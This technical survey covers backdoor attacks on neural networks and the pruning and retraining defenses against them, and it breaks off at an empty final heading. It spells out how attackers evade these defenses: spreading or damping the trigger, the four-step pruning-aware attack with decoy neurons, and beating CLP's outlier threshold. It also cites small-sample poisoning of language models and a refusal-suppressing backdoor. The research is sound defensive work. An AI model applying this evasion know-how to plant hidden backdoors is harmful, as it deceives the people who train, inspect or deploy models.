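# Backdoor attacks that resist pruning by spreading the trigger across many neurons

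## Backdoors and what it means to spread one across neurons

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a neural network shows only when its input contains a trigger, a pattern or change chosen by an attacker. On all other inputs, the network behaves normally. Many defenses rely on the assumption that a backdoor sits in a few neurons, a network's small computing units. They try to find and delete those neurons, which is called pruning. Since 2018, researchers have designed attacks meant to leave no such neurons, some by spreading the trigger's effect across many neurons.

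In the best-known example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) trained a classifier of U.S. traffic signs that was 89.3% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 90.0% for one without the backdoor. But it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow square the size of a Post-it note was added to them. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. An owner who checks such a model on ordinary photographs sees nothing wrong, because those photographs don't contain the yellow square that triggers the error.

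### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

A network learns to classify by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another, until its answers match the labels on a set of training examples. Someone who can alter the examples can therefore teach it an extra rule. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues picked a random fraction of the training images and added copies with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. They gave the copies a wrong label of their choosing. The pixel predicts that label perfectly, so the network learns to use it during ordinary training, along with the shapes of the digits. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On images with the pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

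Some attackers use "clean-label" poisoning, in which they add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, the class they want the model to output. This is harder to spot because every poisoned image still has its correct label.

Three percentages describe a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, exclude images that already belong to the target class from this rate, since these would count as successes even without a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, and some triggers depend on it far more than others. Wang and colleagues compared several attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten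 classes. A fixed patch reached 100% attack success at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. At the same rates, SSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image, reached 98.1%, 84.1% and 48.3%.

When the training set is large, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than the poisoning rate. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved for a family of simple classifiers that an attack can succeed with a vanishingly small poisoned fraction if the number of poisoned examples is large enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found something similar in language models. They needed only 250 poisoned documents to teach models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, though 100 were too few. The largest model had trained on more than 20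 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

### Neurons, channels and latent representations

A network is a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The neuron's output, called its activation, is *a* = φ(*w* · *a*′ + *b*), where *a*′ is the previous layer's output, *w* the weights, *b* the bias and φ the function. The most common φ, ReLU, outputs zero for any negative total and leaves positive totals unchanged, so a neuron can be active on some inputs and output zero on others. A neuron that is hardly active on clean inputs is called dormant.

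Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. The units that share a filter form a channel. In work on pruning, a neuron in a convolutional layer is a whole output channel, so pruning a neuron means deleting that channel.

*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) calls the vector of a hidden layer's activations the latent representation of the input. Defenses usually examine the penultimate layer, where the activations reflect the most abstract features that the network extracts.

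### Dormant neurons and spare capacity

Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign model and found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the remaining neurons. To check that these three groups caused the errors, the researchers multiplied their input weights by 20 and then retrained the final layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The multiplication lowered accuracy on triggered images from 61.6% to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell less, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

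The pattern was less consistent in the early layers. The digit classifiers had first-layer filters devoted to the trigger, but the researchers saw none in the traffic-sign models. They suggested that the network might build its trigger detector over several layers.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found the same kind of dormant neurons in a face recognizer whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses and in a speech recognizer whose trigger was a noise pattern. They reasoned that a network that learns a second behavior without losing the first must have had spare capacity. Engineers already knew that they could delete a large fraction of a network's neurons to save computation without hurting its accuracy, so unused neurons were the obvious place for a backdoor to end up. That idea led to Fine-Pruning, which removes dormant neurons and then briefly retrains the model on clean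 data. A related defense, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), raises one neuron's activation at a time and checks whether the model's output jumps toward one class.

Manoj and Blum formalized the capacity argument. Their "memorization capacity" counts how many separate sets of irrelevant inputs a learner can label arbitrarily while still classifying normal data correctly. No backdoor of the kind they study can succeed if this capacity is zero, but if it is greater, the learner can end up "learning two classifiers in one". In their simplest case, the clean data never vary along certain directions of the input space, so they don't constrain the classifier's weights along those directions. A trigger can use these weights by shifting inputs along the same directions.

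This supports only half of the dormant-neuron explanation. A backdoor needs an unused direction, but that direction need not line up with any one coordinate. Manoj and Blum show that with enough excess dimensions, even a random direction usually works as a trigger, and a random direction has a small component along nearly every coordinate. If the same holds inside a hidden layer, a network can have plenty of room for a backdoor even if no particular neuron is reserved for it.

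Attackers can still use dormant neurons in current language models. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues needed to edit fewer than ten of more than 12,000 neurons. Whether backdoors learned in training are equally concentrated seems to depend on the behavior they trigger. In *ToxScreen* (2026), pruning half of a language model's attention heads or feed-forward layers cut the success rate of a backdoor that suppresses refusals from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, while the model kept about three quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. The paper describes a second backdoor, which turned the model's tone negative, as "at least as distributed as general capability". The contrast is modest at that level of pruning, since the second backdoor's success rate also fell, from 46% to about 26%, with a similar drop in the knowledge score.

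### Two attackers

An attacker's options for dealing with telltale neurons depend on what the attacker controls. NIST (2025), the U.S. standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its parameters.

A poisoning-only attacker can alter some training data but cannot control the training procedure. Wang and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who might add images to a public dataset and wait for someone to train on it. A training-control attacker trains the model or sets its weights, then gives it to others. This could be a cloud service that trains models for paying customers, or a stranger who uploads a finished model for others to download.

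An attacker who controls training can inspect the neurons, add a penalty for any that look suspicious, and test the model against the expected defense before delivering it. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it will face. An attacker who can only poison the data can practice on a substitute model, but which neurons end up carrying the trigger depends on the victim's training run.

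### Sharing, damping and spreading

Defenses use different criteria to identify backdoor neurons. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists neurons that are inactive on clean data, neurons that are sensitive to noise, and neurons whose activation changes strongly when the trigger is present. The last kind are compromised neurons in the strict sense. An attacker can hide a backdoor from these searches in at least three ways.

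**Sharing** means that the backdoor uses the same neurons as normal classification, however few they are, so the defender cannot prune them without damaging the model. The pruning-aware attack that Liu and colleagues built in 2018 to test their own defense works this way.

**Damping** reduces the trigger's effect on suspicious neurons while still letting the signal through. Tan and Shokri did this by training a model to scale down the activations of its backdoor neurons while preserving the pathways through them.

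**Spreading** divides the trigger's effect among many neurons, so that no single one stands out. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents Grond, an attack that aims to do this by repeatedly suppressing prominent neurons during training.

Papers often conflate the three. *3S-Attack* (2025) attributes its resistance to Fine-Pruning to features that "engage a wide range of neurons", so that the neurons for normal features and for the trigger "may overlap". The first phrase describes spreading and the second describes sharing. A backdoor spread over a whole layer inevitably shares neurons with normal classification, but a backdoor that isn't spread can share them too.

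Wang and colleagues similarly conclude, without enough evidence, that their backdoor is distributed across the entire network. Their evidence is that it survived Fine-Pruning until almost all 512 channels of the layer were gone. But Fine-Pruning deletes the least active neurons first, so a backdoor confined to a few of the most active neurons would survive just as long.

*Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which attacks networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, attributes its backdoor's survival under pruning to the trigger sharing neurons with the network's normal work. According to the paper, clean-label poisoning does not edit the weights directly, so the network must learn the trigger with neurons that are already in use. That is plausible, but poisoning alone does not guarantee sharing, because Gu and colleagues also planted their backdoors through training data, and their networks still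 developed neurons dedicated to the trigger.

### A toy example

An example with a layer of 100 neurons shows how spreading hides a backdoor. On clean inputs, the neurons' activations vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The next stage adds them up with output weights of 1, and the model predicts the target class if the total is large enough. Because the activations are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √100, or 10, on clean inputs.

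If a network's output depends on the sum of 100 neurons' activations, a backdoor trigger can raise that sum by 50 either by shifting one neuron by 50 or by shifting all 100 by 0.5. Both triggers have the same effect on the output.

Pruning the most shifted neuron removes all of the first backdoor but only 1% of the second. Pruning ten neurons still leaves 90% of the second, and the defender would have to prune half the layer to halve it.

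The second backdoor is also hard to detect one neuron at a time, because the trigger moves each neuron by only half a standard deviation. If the variation follows a bell curve and the defender flags inputs that put a given neuron more than two standard deviations above its clean average, the test flags about 2% of clean inputs and 7% of triggered ones, which makes it nearly useless. The same rule applied to the sum also flags about 2% of clean inputs, but it catches 99.9% of triggered ones, because the trigger moves the sum by 50 and the sum's standard deviation is only 10. Spreading a trigger therefore hides it from tests of single neurons, but not from every test of the layer.

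In the same layer, suppose the first attacker damps the single neuron by dividing its activation by 100 on all inputs and multiplying its output weight by 100. The trigger now shifts the neuron by only 0.5, so a defender who ranks neurons by the raw size of the shift may miss it. But the whole backdoor still runs through that neuron, and pruning it would remove the backdoor. The neuron's standard deviation on clean inputs is now 0.01, so the trigger still shifts it by 50 standard deviations.

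The trigger is harder to detect in real layers, where neurons tend to vary together. If every pair of neurons in the example had a correlation of just 0.1, the clean standard deviation of the sum would be 33, and the trigger would shift the sum by only 1.5 standard deviations. The defender also has to know which combination of neurons to examine. Activation Clustering is one way to look for it. The method collects the latent representations of all inputs that the model assigns to one class, compresses them, and checks whether they fall into two distinct groups.

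That test caught *3S-Attack* on both datasets shown, traffic signs and animal photographs, even though pruning had failed on both. The paper attributes this weakness to the attacker's lack of control over training. Tan and Shokri had that control, so they could penalize differences between clean and triggered activations across the whole layer, which trained their models to evade this kind of test as well.

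## How defenses look for backdoor neurons

A defender who knew the trigger could find the compromised neurons directly, by running the same images through the model with and without it and comparing the activations. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, named this comparison trigger-activated change, or TAC. For channel *k* of a layer,

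TACₖ = average over images *x* of ‖*F*ₖ(*x*) − *F*ₖ(*T*(*x*))‖

where *F*ₖ(*x*) is the channel's output for image *x*, *T*(*x*) is the same image with the trigger added, and the double bars give the size of the difference. Only the attacker, or a researcher who planted the backdoor, can compute it. Everyone else has to measure something that tends to accompany a high TAC, such as low activity on clean images or unusually large weights. An attacker can then try to build a model in which that substitute no longer points to the neurons carrying the trigger.

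The nine defenses described here date from 2018 to 2023, so their published results cover attacks from those years. Researchers still test new attacks against them. Xu and colleagues included all but ABS among the 17 defenses in their 2025 paper.

### Fine-Pruning

Fine-Pruning, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, targets dormant neurons. The defender runs clean images through the model and records each neuron's average activation. They then delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a preset limit. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because deleting a neuron there changes the model's behavior more than deleting one in an earlier layer.

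Pruning went through roughly three phases in the tested models. It first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered images activated, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that only the trigger activated, and the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held steady. Finally, it removed neurons that clean images need, and clean accuracy began to drop. The defender sees only clean accuracy and can't tell when the second phase is over, so they have to keep pruning until clean accuracy starts to drop.

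The last step is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean data. It restores some of the accuracy lost to pruning and changes the remaining neurons. Fine-tuning without pruning often left the backdoor in place because training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with that weight. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every clean image, the gradients of its weights are zero, so fine-tuning on clean images doesn't change them.

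Pruning therefore works only if the backdoor neurons have low activations on clean images. Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack breaks this assumption by using the same neurons for clean images and the trigger. The defense then depends on fine-tuning, which can at least change these neurons because they are active on clean images and so have nonzero gradients.

Fine-tuning also has a weakness, because it starts from weights the attacker chose. If a nearby set of weights fits the clean data well and still contains the backdoor, fine-tuning may settle there. Liu and colleagues had no proof that an attacker couldn't arrange this. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase any backdoor, but only because fine-tuning would then amount to retraining the model from scratch.

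### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) tries to recover the trigger itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut into the target class. It normally takes a large change to make a model classify every image as, say, a stop sign. But if stop signs are a backdoor's target class, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough.

The defender takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that moves clean images from all other classes into it. The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which gives the colors, and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a number from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (cover it completely). A patched pixel has the value (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ. The search looks for the *m* and Δ that minimize

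classification loss for the class under test + λ · |*m*|

The loss is low when the model assigns the patched images to that class, and |*m*| is the sum of all the mask values. λ sets how much the patch's size counts relative to the loss. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch worked on more than 99% of images.

This gives one patch per class, and the defender looks for one that is abnormally small. Each class's score is the distance between its patch size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. The factor 1.4826 makes the scale comparable to standard deviations. The method flags a class as a backdoor target if its patch is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. In the 2019 tests, all six backdoored models had a class that scored above 3, and no class in their clean counterparts reached 2. In a face recognizer with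 1,283 classes, the method found the real target but also flagged 23 classes that were not targets.

Using the reconstructed patch in place of the trigger, the defender runs clean images with and without it, ranks the neurons in the second-to-last layer by the average difference in their activations, and prunes the highest-ranked ones. This difference is an approximate TAC, and its accuracy depends on how closely the patch imitates the trigger. In a traffic-sign model, the neurons most relevant to the backdoor had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed patch and 304 with the real trigger. The match was worse in a face recognizer whose attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The averages there were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1, and the patch was less than a tenth the size of the real trigger and in a different part of the image.

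Wang and colleagues also found that the attack still worked when they kept only the top 1% of neurons and set the rest to zero. Those neurons are therefore sufficient for the backdoor, but pruning them removes it only if they are also necessary. Setting 99% of a layer to zero also removes most of the evidence for competing classes, so even a weak trigger signal could determine the output. The backdoor could still work after the top 1% are pruned if the rest of the layer carries enough of its signal.

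Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images of every class, and that most classes have no backdoor. *ABS* (Liu, Lee et al., 2019) tested the size assumption on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse detected every backdoored model when the trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of them at 6%, and none at larger sizes. Its search for the trigger can also find the wrong pattern. In a model whose target class was airplanes, it found something close to the real trigger from 60% of random starting points and a wing-like shape from the other 40%. Pruning the neurons that respond to the wing would make the model worse at recognizing airplanes and might leave the backdoor intact.

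### ABS

ABS, a scanner from the same researchers, starts from the neurons and works back to the trigger. It checks whether a model has a backdoor but does not repair the model. It needs only one clean image per class.

The defender runs an image through the model and records all the activations. They then set one neuron to a range of different values, holding the rest of its layer fixed and recomputing everything after that layer. This gives a curve for each class that shows how the model's output for that class changes with the neuron's value. In the paper's illustration, a compromised neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal image, and raising it to 70 increases the output for the target class from 0.1 to 1.2.

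In a ReLU network these curves are made of straight segments, and a defender could in theory compute them exactly. But the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and even an efficient version of the computation took hours on a complex model. ABS therefore samples points along each curve and adds more wherever three neighboring points don't lie roughly on a line.

A neuron looks suspicious if it can raise one class's score much more than any other's on every image. To measure this, the defender finds the smallest increase the neuron gives each class across the images, then subtracts the second-largest of these values from the largest. Using this difference filters out many ordinary neurons, which often represent a feature that several classes share and so raise those classes' scores together.

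Some harmless neurons still get a high score, because the defender can set them to values that no real image would produce. So for each of the ten highest-scoring neurons, the defender tries to build a small input pattern that increases the neuron's activation while changing the rest of its layer as little as possible. If adding that pattern to other clean images makes the model assign most of them to the suspected class, the model probably has a backdoor.

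Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored models and 144 clean ones, covering seven network designs and six datasets. They reported a detection rate of over 90% in most cases and 100% in many. Their comparison with Neural Cleanse uses a different measure for each method. The rate for ABS is the average success rate of the patterns it reconstructed, while the rate for Neural Cleanse is the share of backdoored models it detected.

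In the backdoored models, reconstructed patterns worked on at least 77% of images, and in most groups of models they worked on nearly all images. The highest rate for a clean model was 80%, but within each type of model, the backdoored ones had rates at least 10 points higher than the best clean one. Some of the patterns with high rates in clean models looked like deer antlers. These models linked antlers so strongly with the class "deer" that adding antlers to other images worked much like a trigger.

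A limitation of ABS that matters more for triggers spread across many neurons is its assumption that "the target label output activation can be elevated by stimulating one inner neuron", without stimulating several together. The researchers noted that testing groups of neurons would need little new code but a much larger search. A layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs and about 290 billion groups of five.

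The 100-neuron layer in the earlier toy example shows a second difficulty. In the spread version, every neuron feeds the output equally, so raising any one of them by 50 would produce the target class. The first stage of ABS would therefore find 100 equally good suspects. The second stage would search for an input pattern that raises one neuron a lot and leaves the other 99 unchanged. That search would penalize the real trigger, which raises all 100 neurons a little.

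Liu, Lee and colleagues tried to defeat their own scanner, ABS, by training backdoored models with one of three added penalties: on the variation of activations within a layer, on the average difference between clean and triggered activations, or on the largest such difference. They strengthened each penalty until clean accuracy had dropped by about three points or the penalized quantity was almost zero. ABS still detected all of these models, but only after they raised the number of suspect neurons from 10 to 40. The penalties therefore made the compromised neurons harder to find but did not remove them. Deep feature space trojans, a later kind of attack, did evade the scanner.

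### ANP and CLP: pruning the most sensitive neurons

Later pruning methods stopped relying on dormancy. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for neurons that react strongly to small changes in their own weights. Their method, ANP, multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, so that its output becomes

φ((1 + *r*ₖ) *w*ₖ · *a*′ + (1 + *s*ₖ) *b*ₖ)

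The defender searches for the values of *r*ₖ and *s*ₖ, within a small limit, that most reduce accuracy on clean images. Wu and Wang found that backdoored models made more errors than a clean one under the same amount of noise. Most of the wrong answers were the target class, even though none of the images contained the trigger. Their explanation was that a backdoor neuron outputs nearly zero on clean images, but slightly larger weights or a slightly larger bias can be enough to switch it on.

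To decide which neurons to prune, the defender gives each one a mask value *m*ₖ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. They then choose the masks that minimize

α · (loss on clean images) + (1 − α) · (loss on clean images under the worst noise)

The first term protects ordinary accuracy, while the second lowers the masks of neurons that make the network vulnerable to noise. α sets the balance between them. The defense then prunes neurons whose masks fall below a threshold, without retraining the network. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so Wu and Wang could fit the masks with 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

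In Wu and Wang's 2021 tests, ANP cut the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%. Other researchers got weaker results. Zheng and colleagues also used 500 images on CIFAR-10, but seven attacks still succeeded 18% of the time on average after ANP. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, used five times as many clean images, and the average across ten attacks was still 30%. The results differ most for SIG, whose trigger is a pattern of faint stripes. Wu and Wang reduced its success rate to 0.3%, but in Zhu and colleagues' test it stayed at 97%. Zheng and colleagues remarked that ANP needs careful tuning for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

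ANP assumes that backdoor neurons are more sensitive to weight noise than other neurons are. Both spreading and sharing can undermine this.

CLP, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed, needs no images at all. It measures how much a channel could amplify a change in the input. Mathematicians call the largest possible ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input the function's Lipschitz constant. If a small trigger changes a channel's output a great deal, that channel must have a large one. Computing the exact constant is difficult, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel *k* in layer *l*, it is

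‖*F*ₖ‖ ≤ ‖*w*ₖ‖ · σ(*W*₁) · σ(*W*₂) ⋯ σ(*W*ₗ₋₁)

Here ‖*w*ₖ‖ measures the size of the channel's weights, and σ(*W*ᵢ) is the largest factor by which the weights of layer *i* can stretch an input. The σ terms are the same for every channel in a layer, so the ranking within a layer depends only on ‖*w*ₖ‖. CLP prunes any channel whose value is more than *u* standard deviations above its layer's average, with *u* = 3 on CIFAR-10.

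Zheng and colleagues checked the bound against TAC in a model with a BadNets backdoor, which is triggered by a fixed patch. Most of the channels with extremely high TAC also had an abnormally high bound. In their 2022 tests against seven attacks, CLP lowered the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. CLP took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

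CLP removes only outliers, so an attacker can evade it by spreading the backdoor over enough channels. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a layer's channels carry the backdoor and share the same raised value, while the other channels share a lower one. The backdoor channels then lie √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations above the layer's average, no matter how large the raise is. That is almost 10 standard deviations if they make up 1% of the layer, so CLP removes them, but exactly 3 if they make up 10%. At *u* = 3, CLP therefore removes none of the backdoor channels if the attacker spreads the backdoor evenly over at least a tenth of the layer. In real networks the other channels also vary, which makes the backdoor channels stand out even less.

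An attacker who controls training can also use the damping trick from the toy example, which leaves a ReLU network's behavior unchanged. This lowers the damped channel's CLP value a hundredfold, although the channel's larger outgoing weights may make the trick detectable in the next layer. The rescaling doesn't work against ANP because ANP's noise is proportional to the weights.

### RNP: unlearning and recovery

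ANP and CLP both look for sensitivity, whereas with RNP the defender deliberately damages the model and examines how it recovers. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) first changed the model's weights to increase its error on a few hundred clean images, until its accuracy was close to random guessing. None of the images contained the trigger, so this mostly destroyed normal classification and left the backdoor in place. The damaged model tended to assign every clean image to the target class, so they could tell which class the attacker had chosen.

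In the second stage, they froze the damaged weights and gave each filter a multiplier, which started at 1 and could fall as low as 0. They then trained only the multipliers to recover accuracy on the same images, because training every weight would have undone the damage without revealing which filters to prune. Li and colleagues argue that with only the multipliers to adjust, the model has to use its backdoor filters for normal classification, and that this pushes their multipliers toward zero. The defender then returns to the original model and prunes filters, starting with those that have the lowest multipliers, until the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.

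In the 2023 experiments, pruning 41 neurons cut the success rate of a BadNets attack from 100% to 0.2%. RNP did better than ANP against 9 of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues found that ANP failed against some attacks in which the attacker controlled training. They suggested that the backdoor neurons in those models were too intertwined with normal features for weight noise to expose them.

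RNP can have the same problem. It allows for some overlap between the neurons for normal classification and those for the backdoor, but it works only if most of the backdoor survives the unlearning stage. If the trigger depends on the same filters as normal classification, unlearning damages both. Recovery is then unlikely to turn down the filters that the trigger uses, because the model needs them to classify clean images.

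### Why retraining can reach every weight

All the pruning methods repair a network by choosing whether to keep or delete each neuron. In ResNet-18, that gives the defender 4,810 choices, while retraining can adjust all 11 million weights, each by a different amount. When every neuron carries mostly normal signal and a little of the backdoor, deleting a neuron removes both, but retraining could in principle remove only the backdoor's part. In the toy layer with the spread backdoor, small changes to each neuron's incoming weights could stop all 100 from responding to the trigger.

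Fine-tuning on clean data alone does little to cause those changes. Zhu and colleagues took a model with a Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a faint picture mixed into the whole image, and fine-tuned it on 5% of the clean training data for 100 epochs (passes through that data). The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer barely changed and had tiny gradients, whether or not their TAC was high. The model already classified the clean images well, so fine-tuning had almost no error to correct.

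Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018 that fine-tuning misses backdoor neurons because they are dormant, but in Zhu and colleagues' account, even a fully active backdoor neuron can survive. Moving the trigger onto active neurons therefore doesn't automatically make it vulnerable to fine-tuning, and a defender needs an additional objective that changes the weights.

### FT-SAM, I-BAU and FST

Zhu and colleagues' method, FT-SAM, adds noise to the weights during retraining. They had observed that backdoor neurons often have large weights, which may allow the trigger's features to override normal ones. FT-SAM therefore looks for weights *w* that solve

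min over *w* of max over ε of *L*(*w* + ε)

where *L* is the loss on clean images and ε is a change to the weights. The limit on ε is relative, so large weights can change more than small ones. At each step, the defender finds the change that does the most harm, calculates the gradient at the altered weights, and uses it to update the original ones. The altered model makes more errors on clean images than the original does, so the gradients are no longer tiny, and they are largest for neurons with a high TAC.

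In 2023 tests of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM lowered the average attack success rate from 95.7% to 2.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it only to 38.8%. With FT-SAM, average clean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1%. The method works best if the backdoor is in neurons with large weights. An attacker can remove this advantage by keeping the weights even across neurons, but FT-SAM still changes every weight, so it doesn't fail completely.

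Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, put the noise in the images instead. Their method, I-BAU, searches for a single change δ that causes the most errors when added to every clean image, then retrains the model to classify the changed images correctly. It solves

min over θ of max over δ of the average of *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ), *y*ᵢ)

where θ stands for all the model's weights, *y*ᵢ is the correct label of image *x*ᵢ, and a preset limit bounds the size of δ. Because δ only has to cause errors of some kind, the defender does not need to know the target class or search for a patch class by class, as in Neural Cleanse.

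Simply alternating between finding δ and retraining against it gave results that varied widely over 20 runs. The best δ depends on the current weights, and simple alternation ignores how it will shift as they change. I-BAU estimates that shift and includes it in each update, hence the "implicit hypergradient" in the title. In the 2021 tests, I-BAU still worked with only 100 clean images, too few for any of the six defenses that Zeng and colleagues compared it with.

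I-BAU doesn't rank neurons, so hiding the backdoor from a neuron-by-neuron search doesn't help an attacker against it. It retrains the model against one change of limited size that works on every image, on the assumption that the trigger acts like such a change. This retraining can evidently remove other kinds of trigger too. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, I-BAU reduced the success rate of WaNet, which warps images, to 0.9%, and that of SSBA, whose triggers differ from image to image, to 2.9%. It also lowered average clean accuracy from 91.2% to 88.2%.

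FST, from *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), acts on the model's last layer. That layer assigns a class by applying weights *w* to the features that the rest of the network has extracted. FST retrains the whole model on clean data to minimize

classification loss + α · ⟨*w*, *w*ᵒʳⁱ⟩

where *w*ᵒʳⁱ is the last layer's original weights and α sets the strength of the added term. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two sets of weights point in the same direction. Minimizing it turns the last layer away from its original position. The earlier layers then have to change their features to keep the model accurate, and the hope is that the link between the trigger and the target class breaks along the way.

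FST works indirectly because a defender without the trigger cannot produce the backdoor's features and push them away directly. According to Xu and colleagues, FST assumes that backdoor and normal features can be separated. If an attacker makes them nearly identical, the trigger's features may move along with the normal ones and lead to the same class as before.

### The defenses compared

None of the nine methods needs the attacker's poisoned training data. CLP needs only the model's weights, and the others need some clean images.

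| Defense | What it measures | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Each neuron's average activation on clean images | Clean data | Backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images |
| Neural Cleanse | The smallest patch that forces each class, then the change in activation that the patch causes | Clean data (its authors used the training set) | One small patch works on every image, and most classes have no backdoor |
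| ABS | How far a single neuron can lift one class above the others | One clean image per class | Stimulating one neuron is enough to produce the target class |
| ANP | The effect of small, proportional changes to a neuron's weights and bias | Clean data (500 images in its main tests) | Backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive to these changes |
| CLP | An upper bound on how much a channel can amplify a change in the input | Nothing beyond the model | Backdoor channels are outliers within their layer |
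| RNP | Which filters get low multipliers when a damaged model recovers | Clean data (500 images on CIFAR-10) | Most of the backdoor survives when the model unlearns clean images |
| FT-SAM | Loss under the most harmful change to the weights | Clean data (5% of the training set in its tests) | Backdoor neurons tend to have large weights |
| I-BAU | Loss under the most harmful single change added to every image | Clean data (as few as 100 images) | The trigger acts like one change of limited size |
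| FST | How closely the new last layer matches the original | Clean data | Backdoor features separate from normal ones when the features shift |

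## The pruning-aware attack of 2018

Liu and colleagues, who introduced Fine-Pruning, also built the first attack designed to defeat pruning. Their pruning-aware attack puts the backdoor in neurons that the model also needs for clean inputs and gives the defender useless neurons to prune instead.

### Pruning against ordinary backdoors

Liu and colleagues first reproduced three known backdoors. A face recognizer for 1,283 people identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A recognizer of spoken digits reported the next digit up when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign detector mistook a sign with a Post-it note on it for one of the other two kinds it could detect. Any wrong answer counted as a success in the traffic-sign attack, so they measured its success as the share of clean accuracy that the trigger destroyed.

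They then pruned the last convolutional layer of each model until clean accuracy had fallen by about 4 percentage points. This cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The success rate dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. An attacker can therefore prune those neurons first, without much harm to the model, and train the backdoor into the rest.

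### How the attack works

The attacker controls training and proceeds in four steps:

1. They train the model on clean data.
2. They delete neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, as a defender would. They choose how many to delete.
3. They retrain the smaller network on poisoned data. If it can't learn both the normal task and the backdoor, they restore one neuron and train again, repeating this until both work well enough.
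4. They put the remaining deleted neurons back with their old weights, but lower their biases so that they stay dormant.

The fourth step is necessary because the user specified the network's architecture and expects a model of that size. Retraining may have changed the signals that reach the restored neurons, so the attacker lowers their biases enough to keep each neuron's total negative, which makes ReLU output zero. Apart from the lower biases, these neurons look as they would in an honestly trained model, where they would also be dormant.

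A defender who ranks neurons by their average activation on clean inputs prunes the restored neurons first, because they rank lowest. These neurons are decoys that always output zero, so deleting them changes neither clean accuracy nor the backdoor. After that, every deletion removes a neuron that the model uses for its normal task, so clean accuracy begins to fall and the defender stops.

Pruning eventually disabled the backdoor in the face recognizer, but by then clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech recognizer, accuracy and attack success fell together. Reducing attack success to 13% lowered accuracy by about 4 points with the ordinary speech backdoor, but by 55 points with the pruning-aware one. In the traffic-sign detector, attack success stayed high even as pruning reduced clean accuracy.

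### A concentrated backdoor

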